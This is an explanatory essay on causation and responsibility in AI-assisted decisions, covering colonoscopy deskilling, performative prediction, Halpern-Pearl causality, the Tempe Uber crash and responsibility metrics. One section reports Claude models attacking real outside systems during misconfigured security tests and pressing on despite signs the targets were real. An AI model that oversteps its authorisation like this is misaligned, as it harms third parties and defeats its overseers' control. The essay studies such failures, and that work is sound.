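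However, this was an observational study with no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382 over the same period, because Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London said the heavier workload could explain the fall. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could partly be chance, since unusually high rates tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

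Several doctors and researchers responded to the study in the same journal. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors practise less of what the software does and put more attention into other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities needed when the software is missing or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with the software off. Another letter, by Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the image when AI was on, which suggests that they were waiting for the AI to mark something. In their reply, the researchers who ran the study called it "hypothesis-generating".

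Other studies have not found a loss. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reported on 4,712 matched patients at a Japanese hospital that had installed the software in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection did not decline in the rooms without the software, and the doctors who had found the most adenomas at the start improved. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, also notes that the research team included developers of the software.

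*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for the kinds of patient they saw, the last figure was about the same as the first. The results are consistent with a modest loss among experienced doctors, but probably not one as large as in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while theirs had stopped completely, so a loss might be temporary.

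Neither study randomly assigned doctors to use AI or never use it. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, came closer by choosing at random which US Veterans Health Administration hospitals got the software. Detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at these hospitals and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the others. Doctors at the other hospitals did not have the devices, so a loss of skill from using them is unlikely to explain the difference. This is good evidence that the global effect on detection was positive there, but the study did not measure how well doctors did after losing the software. Evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weak for now. It is more plausible that doctors search less carefully while they are in the habit of relying on AI.

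### Predictions that change what they predict

A tool's accuracy can also change when people act on its predictions. In a hypothetical example, a tool that predicts injuries flags 30 of 100 families. Without visits, seven children in the flagged families and three in the other 70 would be injured. Workers visit the flagged families and prevent all seven injuries. The records then show no injuries among the "high-risk" families and three among the "low-risk" ones. An auditor who compared the flags with these outcomes would conclude that the tool had ranked the families backwards, although it had flagged the families of seven of the ten children in danger.

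A tool that predicts whether a child will be removed from home can have the opposite problem and seem accurate because its scores led to the removals, as in the loop that the ACLU's auditors described.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem its formal treatment in machine learning, and they call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their notation, θ is the model's settings, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on that model. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss, or penalty for error, on a case Z, then its performative risk is

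PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ).

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the cases used to judge them. Standard machine learning assumes instead that the distribution of cases stays the same whichever model people use.

High accuracy after a model comes into use can be a sign that the model is causing harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who would have benefited go untreated and die sooner, so the model still separates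 long survivors from short ones very well.

They also prove that, when everyone or no one previously got the treatment, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to patients' outcomes. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 20 percent of the people to whom it gives a 20 percent risk go on to have the outcome. If the model had led doctors to change the treatment of some group, and the treatment worked, that group's outcomes would have changed and the old predictions would no longer match them.

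Researchers can test for performativity before they build a model. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions to cases at random and checking whether outcomes differ between the groups. If a and b are the shares of cases with the outcome under each of the two predictions, the number of cases needed in each group, at the usual 5 percent significance level, is

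N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

If one prediction leads to injuries in 10 percent of cases and the other in 5 percent, N is about 213. If the rates are 10 and 9 percent, N is about 6,600. With N cases, the test would detect the difference only about half the time, so a reliable study would need roughly twice as many. A small office might never have enough cases to tell whether its predictions affect outcomes. The method also assumes that a prediction has the same effect on every kind of case, so it could miss an effect that helps some people and harms others equally. In a child-protection office, it would require showing workers made-up scores for real children, and Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that such tests can be unethical.

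### When a model learns from its own effects

Developers usually respond to falling accuracy by retraining the model on recent data. If people have been acting on its predictions, those data partly reflect the effects of the predictions.

In another invented example, children in a certain kind of family have a 20 percent risk of injury without help. The office gives more help to families with higher predicted risks, and each percentage point of predicted risk brings enough help to lower the actual risk by half a point. The developers train the first version of the tool on records from before it was used, and each later version on outcomes recorded while the previous version was in use.

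| Version of the model | Predicted risk | Actual risk, given the help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 15% |
| 3 | 15% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 13.75% |
| Eventually | 13.3% | 13.3% |

The first prediction was correct for families who get no help. The second version learns from families who got help because of the first, so it predicts a lower risk, the office offers less help, and injuries rise. With repeated retraining, the predictions settle at 13.3 percent, where they match the outcomes and further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the loss function is well behaved and small changes in the model cause only small enough changes in the cases. Otherwise it may never settle. In the example, if each point of predicted risk led to help that lowered the actual risk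 by a full point, the predictions would alternate between 20 percent and zero.

Even a stable model can lead people to make bad decisions. If a manager saw 13.3 percent and decided that these families needed no help, their injury rate would rise to 20 percent. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same danger for models that predict which patients will return to hospital. If the hospital prevents readmissions and then retrains the model on those results, the model can underestimate the risk for future patients who don't get the same help.

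The most accurate model may also differ from the stable one. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, half of a bank's applicants have a 70 percent chance of default and the other half 30 percent. The bank charges higher interest to applicants with higher predicted risks, so each point by which a prediction differs from 50 percent moves the actual risk a further fifth of a point in the same direction. Repeated retraining leads to predictions of 75 and 25 percent, which match the actual risks. But predictions of 83 and 17 percent have a smaller average squared error, even though the actual risks are then 77 and 23 percent. These predictions move the risks further from 50 percent, which makes outcomes easier to predict. A bank that cared only about this measure of accuracy would exaggerate the difference between the two groups, and more of its high-risk applicants would default.

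Retraining can also preserve mistakes. Gower-Winter and Krempl cite research in which people relied too much on a model, and the model produced more false positives after retraining on cases it had already influenced. False negatives can persist too. If a child-protection tool predicts removals and wrongly gives one type of family low scores, workers will visit few of those families and the agency will remove few of their children. After retraining on those records, the tool will still score these families as low-risk.

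Repeated use changes an algorithm's inputs as well as the outcomes. People may alter their behaviour to get a better score. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of customers who change their financial details to suit a credit model. In the invented office, the families' records contain the results of earlier decisions. Suppose a neighbour had reported the seven-year-old's family two years earlier, and a worker had closed that report because the tool advised no investigation. The family's record would show one closed report and no findings, just as it would if nothing had been wrong. The tool would have used that record when it gave the teacher's report a 9. If a worker had visited two years earlier and found no food in the house, the new score might have been 16, and the screen would have advised an investigation.

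## Which choice caused the outcome in a single case

Suppose the seven-year-old's parents ask why nobody visited, and the office opens an inquiry. Averages from trials cannot explain a single case, so the investigators need a rule for deciding which choices count as causes of the child's broken arm.

### The but-for test

The usual starting point is the but-for test. An action is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The table applies the test to four versions of the case. In each, the office sends nobody, the child breaks an arm, and a visit would have prevented the injury. Each version specifies what would have happened otherwise, which a real inquiry could only estimate.

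| Version | What happens | Is the worker's choice a but-for cause? | Is the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | The worker follows advice to close the report. Without it she would have investigated | Yes | Yes |
| Same mistake | The worker closes the report as advised. Without advice she would have closed it too | Yes | No |
| Double refusal | The office investigates only if the worker and the tool both favour it. Each separately comes out against | No | No |
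| Unused veto | The office closes unflagged reports after a day unless the worker objects. She doesn't | Yes | Yes |

In the first version, the advice and the choice are both but-for causes of the closed report. The advice led to the choice, which led to the closed report.

In the second version, whether the advice caused the outcome depends on what the inquiry compares the advice with. If the worker would close this report without advice but investigate it when advised to, the advice to close made a difference compared with advice to investigate, but not compared with no advice.

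In the double refusal, neither choice is pivotal, so by this test neither one caused the report to be closed. The worker and the tool's developers could each truthfully say that a different choice on their side would have changed nothing. This is overdetermination, in which more than one thing was enough by itself to produce the outcome. Blaming the manager's rule doesn't help, because a report that both the worker and the tool reject stays closed under any of the rules for sharing a decision.

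With the unused veto, the but-for test has the opposite problem and finds too many causes. If ten workers received the notice, any of them could have stopped the closure, so all ten omissions are but-for causes. So is the parents' decision to leave the child alone at home. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, note that such mismatches with intuition have driven much of the recent work on causes of single events.

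### Changing one thing while holding others in place

The best-known extension of the test comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. It also depends on what would have happened if a choice had been different, but it allows some other facts to be held at their actual values. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) states the current version, called the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, in a form that specifies the alternative choice and outcome. Let M be a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations for how each depends on the others, and let u be the background situation. Then the choice X = x, rather than x′, is a cause of the outcome φ, rather than φ′, if three conditions hold.

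1. (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The choice and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set of other variables W, with actual values w, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] φ′. If the choice had been x′ while those variables kept their actual values, φ′ would have happened instead of φ.
3. No smaller part of X would do.

The sign ⊨ means the statement after it is true in that model and situation, and the square brackets contain the imagined changes. X can be one choice or several. If W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so any individual choice that passes that test also counts as a cause here, including the wrong advice and the unused veto. The model can treat an omission like any other choice by including a variable for whether the worker objected.

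For the same mistake, whether the advice caused the injury now depends on how the worker came to close the report. Suppose she clicked "close" as advised without reading the report, but would have read it and closed it herself if the screen had been blank. The model needs a variable for whether her own reading gave her a reason to close the report, and its actual value is no because she never read it. If we hold that value fixed and remove the advice, nothing leads her to close the report, so the child gets a visit if open reports go to an investigator by default. The advice is therefore a cause, even though the child would have been injured without it. If she had instead read the report and decided to close it before looking at the screen, the advice would not be a cause.

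In pre-emption, one cause produces an outcome before another cause that would have produced it. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, suggest thinking of Suzy as a car's autopilot, Billy as the driver who oversees it, and the bottle as an injured pedestrian.

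In the double refusal, changing only the worker's refusal or only the tool's would still give no visit, so neither refusal alone is a cause. Changing both would give a visit, so the pair is the cause and each refusal is part of it.

These answers depend on which variables the model contains, and two inquiries could build different models of the same morning's events. Beckers and colleagues accept this. They think a model doesn't settle such a dispute by itself, but that the two sides need one to say what they disagree about.

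The definition can also give odd results when one party acts in response to another. Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss an assassin who poisons a victim's coffee only after seeing a bodyguard add an antidote. If the poison is held fixed and the antidote is removed, the victim dies, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival, even though the assassin would not have used the poison without the antidote. One repair is to ignore hypothetical situations that are too abnormal, such as the assassin poisoning coffee that has no antidote in it. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that this is not always enough, and propose a definition that also accounts for what each party knew when it acted.

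### Degrees of responsibility

Being part of a cause is a yes-or-no matter, but people often want to know how much a choice mattered. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility,

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other facts that the inquiry must change, or hold in place, before the outcome depends on the choice. A but-for cause has k = 0 and a degree of 1. Something that isn't part of any cause has a degree of 0.

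| Version | Worker's choice | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | 1 | 1 |
| Same mistake, and she had already decided to close | 1 | 0 |
| Same mistake, and she followed the advice without reading | 1 | 1/2 |
| Double refusal | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Unused veto | 1 | 1 |

In the double refusal, one other refusal has to change before either choice affects the outcome, so each choice gets 1/2. If a supervisor's approval had also been required and the supervisor had refused too, each of the three choices would get 1/3.

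The halves in the double refusal add up to one only by coincidence. In the wrong-advice version the degrees add up to two, and if ten workers ignored the same notice, the degrees for their omissions alone would add up to ten. Degrees of responsibility therefore can't tell us how to divide compensation. A degree measures how far the outcome was from depending on one party's choice, and that distance can be zero for several parties at once. The same degree can also describe different situations. Advice that led the worker to close the report because she followed it blindly gets 1/2, and so does a tool's refusal that merely matched hers.

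The formula can lower a party's degree when that party makes several choices. Suppose the tool checks each report twice, at intake and again on review, and an investigation requires approval at both checks and the worker's consent. All three refuse the seven-year-old's report. Each refusal now gets 1/3, so the tool's second refusal has lowered its degree from 1/2 to 1/3. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that a party should not be able to lower its degree this way. Triantafyllou and Radanovic instead use each party's share of the changes needed to get an investigation, which gives the tool 2/3 and the worker 1/3.

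An inquiry's definition of a cause can greatly change the degrees of responsibility it assigns. Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a card game, Goofspiel, and compared players' degrees under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition with their degrees after correcting for what each player knew. The degrees changed by up to 50 to 112 percent in total, depending on the method for calculating them. Exact calculation also becomes impractical as the number of choices grows, and the inquiry may not know the background situation. When it doesn't, Triantafyllou and Radanovic sample situations that fit the record and average the degrees, though they found that the record sometimes contains too little information for a good estimate.

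### Harmed compared with what?

A choice can cause a bad outcome without being a harm. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses software to decide which brain scans show an operable tumour. The software is more accurate than human readers overall, but it misses one patient's tumour, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that the patient would probably have lived if a person had read the scan. The family concludes that the hospital harmed the patient. The hospital replies that using the software was the best policy, so it is fair to compare the death only with what could have happened under that policy.

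Beckers and colleagues handle this with a default utility, d, which is how well off the person could reasonably expect to be. A choice harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- the actual outcome o is worse than the default, u(o) < d;
- the choice, rather than some alternative, caused o rather than a better outcome o′, so that u(o) < u(o′).

On an invented scale, death is 0 and survival after surgery is 0.8. Reading by a person would have led to 0.8, so the second condition holds whichever side is right. The dispute is about the first condition, which depends on the default, d. If the default is what a human reader would have achieved for this patient, d is 0.8 and the hospital harmed the patient. If it is what the hospital's policy gives a patient with this scan, d is 0 and there was no harm. Beckers and colleagues don't choose between these defaults. They consider it a strength of their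 definition that it traces the dispute to the value of d.

The hospital's choice of default is hard to defend, though. If it used the average result for its patients instead, the patient who died would fall well below it. An earlier definition of harm, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, compares what someone did with a default action. Beckers and colleagues point out that if the default is to follow the guidelines, a doctor who does so and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction has done no harm under this definition. The hospital has a good argument that its policy was justified, but a justified policy can still harm someone. The definition of counterfactual harm that Straitouri and colleagues use for decision tools supports the family's position, since it compares each result with what the unaided expert would have achieved.

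Defaults also distinguish harming people from failing to help them. A customer who doesn't tip leaves the waiter worse off than if they had tipped, but Beckers and colleagues would call this harm only where waiters can expect tips, as in the United States. Likewise, if a child whom a teacher reports as hungry can expect a visit, the office harmed the seven-year-old by closing the report. If the office can visit only 30 families in 100 and nobody can count on being among them, it may just have failed to help the child.

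Whether an action counts as harm depends on the list of alternatives as much as on the default. In another of their examples, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its driver, Bob. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him more. The manufacturer assumes that drivers need ten seconds to take over, and the collision was eight seconds away, so the system had only two options. With only those options in the model, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. But Bob says he could have swerved around the stationary car if the system had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes alerting him as a third option, the car strictly harmed him.

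### The crash in Tempe

In Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, a real car failed to alert its operator in time. The car, a Volvo that Uber had converted for self-driving tests, was travelling at about 45 miles an hour when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road in front of it, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, shows that the operator could control the car directly, as in the first of Poechhacker and Kacianka's three diagrams of the crash. Braking or steering would have switched the automated system off at once.

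The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, changing its classification several times but never classifying her as a pedestrian. After each change it stopped using her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

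The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to then suppress hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and to rely on the operator instead, but the system did not alert her during that second. By the end of it, avoiding the woman would have taken harder braking than Uber's limits allowed, so the car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned only a gentle slowdown. It struck the woman at 39 miles an hour and killed her. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for about five of the last six seconds.

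| Had this been different | Evidence about the result |
|---|---|
| The operator watches the road | She would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce the impact |
| Volvo's own emergency braking stays on | In Volvo's simulation, no collision in 17 of 20 runs and an impact below 10 miles an hour in the other three |
| The software allows for people crossing anywhere and remembers where they have been | In Uber's simulation of its revised software, the car brakes more than 4 seconds before the original impact and there is no collision |
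| The car alerts the operator 1.2 seconds before impact | No estimate, but the car needed 2.1 seconds of hard braking to stop |
| A second operator is in the car | No estimate |

Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems' radars might interfere and the brakes could not prioritize between their commands. Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors, but an independent closed-course test also found that a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially before hitting it.

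The first three rows describe probable but-for causes, and the woman's decision to cross there was probably another. The missing alert probably did not cause the collision, since an alert would have left the operator almost no time to react. It may still have affected whether the woman survived, because even a late reaction could have lowered the speed of the impact. Investigators therefore have to specify whether they are explaining the collision or the woman's death.

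In the double refusal, either refusal was enough to prevent a visit, so the two are parts of one cause. The Tempe crash has the opposite structure. Several safeguards failed, and any one of them would probably have prevented the crash if it had worked, so the crash happened only because all of them failed. Each failure is then a but-for cause with a degree of 1, and adding another safeguard that also fails does not reduce anyone's degree.

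The NTSB nevertheless ranks the causes, naming the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it lists are Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its lack of measures against their complacency, along with the woman's crossing and Arizona's light regulation. The but-for test cannot produce that ranking because it treats the operator, the software and the disabled braking as equal causes. The NTSB doesn't assign fault, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

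The operator's choices also depended partly on Uber's. People watch an automated system less carefully when it rarely fails, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, even though its reviews in the previous year had caught 18 operators using their phones. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings. Better oversight would have made such a crash less likely, but it is much harder to say whether it would have prevented this one than whether emergency braking would have.

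### Misconfigured tests and reckless models

AI agents can cause harm through a similar combination of human error and machine conduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests, and the models were online. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the error was in an outside firm's test environment.

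Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned, which would make the misconfiguration a but-for cause. The models also ran without the safeguards that ship with released versions, as is usual in such tests. Anthropic later tried one set of those safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that it would have blocked all three. Uber had similarly turned off the Volvo's own braking system.

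In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, saying the models thought the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that account and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. The models' conduct was also a cause, since a model that stopped when it saw signs of a real system would have done little or no harm.

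Researchers can restart a model from a chosen point with one fact changed, whereas nobody can repeat the child-protection worker's decision with her screen blank. When Anthropic did this, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 carried on when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A third model had originally stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real, but it kept attacking in most re-runs. Because re-runs vary, they show how often a model would have acted differently, but can't establish what it would have done on the original occasion.

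### Long chains and missing interventions

When many agents pass work to one another, a log of who wrote what is not enough to identify which choice caused an outcome. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes an auditing system for groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors. Each message carries its sender's signature and cites the messages it acts on, so nobody can later forge or delete an entry unnoticed. When something goes wrong, the system excludes any command whose effect never reached the outcome, then applies the modified Halpern-Pearl definition to the rest. Before it reports a cause, it re-runs the incident with that cause changed and checks that the risk falls.

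This system includes a missing intervention as a variable only where someone had a duty to intervene, which limits the omissions that count as possible causes in the unused veto case. If the office had assigned the notice to one worker, her silence would be a candidate cause, but the silence of the other nine would not. Du and Chen grade causes by the same 1/(k + 1) rule, so two commands that were each enough to cause an accident get 1/2 each. They state that these degrees are not shares and need not add up to one. They also merge one party's joint actions before counting, so that no one can lower a degree by splitting up an action.

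The system reports a breach of duty separately from causation, because an agent can break a rule without affecting the outcome or affect the outcome while following every rule. A malicious agent can easily engineer the second case by adopting a policy of doing harm only if a particular colleague sends a routine message. The message then becomes a but-for cause of the harm, much as the antidote did under the assassin's policy. Du and Chen simulated 600 such attacks. The system gave the innocent agent a degree of 1 every time and never found it in breach.

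They also tested the system on teams of language models that solved school mathematics problems. Solvers worked out answers, and an aggregator had a duty to combine them correctly. Between 95 and 98 percent of the failures had joint causes, usually a solver's mistake and the aggregator's failure to do its duty. A method that names one culprit misses half of such a cause. A language model that read the log and named a culprit had an error of 0.589, where 0 is a perfect match with the correct degrees, compared with 0.159 for the audit system. In simulated factory accidents with no culprit, the language model blamed someone every time and the audit system never did. In another set of accidents, a machine started up during maintenance because nobody had sent the required order to halt. The audit system attributed all 74 to the missing order alone, while the language model often blamed an innocent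 party.

These comparisons favour the system because the "correct" degrees come from the same definition of responsibility that it applies. They show that it calculates the definition accurately, but not that the definition is right. The language models were also small or old by current standards, and all the physical accidents were simulated. On 184 existing logs that nobody could re-run, a reduced version of the system identified the right agent 41 percent of the time, no better than the language model. Each additional candidate cause doubles the time the exact calculation takes, and beyond about eight candidates it takes more than a second.

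The audit cannot detect anything the agents arrange outside the recorded channel, or any duty that nobody wrote down. When Du and Chen kept the facts of an incident the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of who was culpable changed in about 70 percent of cases. An office would therefore have to decide whose job it was to read a notice before it could use such a system to explain why the notice went unread.

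## Measuring how much the person contributed

Suppose the inquiry concludes that the tool's advice and the worker's choice both caused the office to close the seven-year-old's report. The parents and the manager may still want to know how much of the result came from the worker. They can't learn this from the degree of responsibility, because several parties can each have a degree of 1.

Designers want to measure a person's contribution before anyone uses a system, to see whether the person they plan to put in charge will affect anything. Auditors want to check whether staff who approve recommendations add anything to them. After a loss, an employer or a court may use the measure to decide how much of the blame or the cost the person should bear. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorized deals, and its chief executive resigned over the bank's failure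 to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether such resignations are justified, given how many false alarms anti-fraud systems raise.

Designers and auditors need to know how much a person contributes on average over many cases, while the inquiry into the child's injury needs to know how much the person contributed in that one case. The two figures can differ widely for the same person.

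### The uncertainty that the tool leaves open

Douer and Meyer's ResQu model gives the average. Its letters differ from the ones used so far. In their notation Z is the action carried out, Y is the automation's classification of the case, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the possible actions z have probabilities p(z), then

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

For a yes-or-no action, entropy is 1 if both answers are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains, on average, for someone who already knows the tool's classification. The difference between H(Z) and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that the tool's output removes. In the model only the person can produce the rest, so the person's share is

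Resp = H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

Suppose a tool flags half of all cases, and a person follows it in all but a random 10 percent. She acts on 90 percent of the flagged cases and 10 percent of the others, which is half of all cases, so the uncertainty about whether she acts, H(Z), is 1 bit. Given whether the tool flagged a case, the remaining uncertainty is 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits. Her share is the remaining uncertainty divided by H(Z), or about 0.47.

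| How often the person departs from the tool, at random | Resp |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| In 2% of cases | 0.14 |
| In 10% of cases | 0.47 |
| In 50% of cases (a coin toss) | 1 |

Douer and Meyer applied the formula to an imagined weapon system that finds and classifies possible targets and whose operator can always overrule it. They measure how well the system and the operator can each tell targets from other objects by sensitivity, the number of standard deviations between the average readings from the two. When the system is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share falls below 20 percent, and at more than three times it is close to zero. When the two are equally sensitive, the operator's share is 40 to 60 percent if both are good and 60 to 80 percent if both are poor, because a poor system gives the operator little reason to change her mind. So a person with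 the authority to make the final decision often has little influence on it.

The operator's share also depends on whether the operator and the designers agree about which mistakes are worse. When the system is three times as sensitive as the operator, the share is below 10 percent if they agree, and between 40 and 50 percent if their thresholds for firing differ by more than a factor of ten. The share rises because a rational operator relies less on a system designed around someone else's priorities.

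The model assigns the same share to an operator who must approve each shot and one who can only veto shots. This is because it leaves out time, and therefore cases where the operator does not respond.

### Coin tosses and careful agreement

The coin-tosser gets a full share even though she adds only noise, because the formula counts noise as a contribution. A person who always does the opposite of what the tool advises gets zero, because anyone who knows the advice can predict her action.

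Careful people can also get low shares. Suppose the invented tool is right in 90 percent of cases, and a worker who never looks at its output is right in all of them. Her decisions differ from the tool's in the 10 percent of cases it gets wrong, so her share is 0.47. The person who follows the tool but departs from it at random has the same share, yet is right only 82 percent of the time. If the developers improve the tool, the careful worker's share drops to 0.14 when the tool is right in 98 percent of cases and to zero when it is always right, although she works exactly as before.

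The same thing happens in the child-protection office. When the worker decided without seeing the tool's output, she picked 20 of the 30 flagged reports and 10 of the other 70. Her share was 0.78 instead of 1, although the tool could not have influenced her. With the advice on her screen, she picked 25 flagged reports and 5 others, and her share was 0.52. Only the fall from 0.78 to 0.52 reflects the tool's influence.

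Douer and Meyer partly answer this by assuming a rational user who knows how reliable the tool is and combines its output with her own information in the best way. Such a user would not toss coins. They also describe the share as the person's unique contribution, and someone who only repeats what the tool would have done has not made one. But an independent check is most useful when the tool goes wrong in a new way, as when Allegheny's database queries returned zeros. The model rules this out by assuming that neither the tool nor the person changes over time. For cases where that assumption fails, Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the share repeatedly and testing how much it depends on the inputs.

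The measure is still useful to a designer, because a predicted share near zero is a good reason to doubt that adding a person to the process will change many decisions. It is a much weaker basis for judging a particular worker.

### A control room in a dairy

In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) found that the operator's contribution was exactly zero in an Israeli cheese factory. An alert there tells the operator that a milk container is empty and needs flushing with detergent. The alert is right 99.975 percent of the time, while operators estimated that their own sense of whether a container is empty is right about 90 percent of the time.

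If the alert sounds, there is a 99.8 percent chance that the container is empty, even when the operator believes it is still full. Climbing up to check an empty container costs 750 shekels in lost production, and flushing a full one costs 5,040. On average, then, checking costs about 748 shekels and flushing about 11. A rational operator always obeys, so the alert fully determines the action.

The researchers then described a case to five people at the factory in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among them thought the action was mostly correct and carried little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager all held the operator fully responsible, and a production worker largely agreed. Douer and colleagues see this as a bias against operators. Five questionnaires are weak evidence for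 that, and the critics reasonably argued that the operator should have consulted the supervisor, who had filled that container half an hour earlier. The calculation includes only flushing and climbing, and a quick call might have been cheaper than either.

### Measured and felt responsibility

The ResQu model predicts what a rational person would contribute. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports an experiment on what real people do, in which 60 students acted as quality inspectors. Each student judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was intact or defective, with help from a red or green light. Half the students had an easy version of the task and half a hard one. Every student used two tools, one that classified 69 percent of items correctly and one that classified 87 percent correctly. They did 100 trials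 with each tool, and only the last 50 counted. Douer and Meyer then put the students' actual choices into the formula.

| Student | Tool | Share the model predicts | Share measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

Most predictions were fairly close, but the less accurate students with the accurate tool contributed almost four times as much as they should have. They overrated their own ability and would have done better by obeying the light, so their large share was a sign of poor decisions. In a second experiment, with 30 students, the gap was similar (43 percent measured, 12 percent predicted). This experiment also included an equally sensitive tool that showed red far more often than was best for the students. They relied on it much less,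 as the model predicts, and their share rose to 85 percent.

The students' sense of their own contribution had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured share across six group averages. That sense depended more on their opinion of the tool than on their actual contribution. The students learned after every trial whether they had been right. A child-protection worker may not find out for months, or ever, so her sense of her own contribution could be much less accurate.

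### Looking back at one decision

Entropy needs a distribution over many cases, so it cannot describe a single past event. For single events, Douer and Meyer (2023) propose two other measures, the share of the information that came from the person and how reasonable her action was.

The information measure compares three estimates of the risk: one from the tool's output alone (S), one from what the person observed alone (P), and one that combines both correctly (C). If C is far from S and close to P, the person supplied most of the information. With D as a standard distance between probability distributions, the Jensen–Shannon distance, the person's share is

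D(C, S) / [D(C, S) + D(C, P)].

If the tool and the person point to exactly the same risk, the person's share is one half. This gives more credit for careful agreement than the average measure, which gives none to a person who always agrees with the tool.

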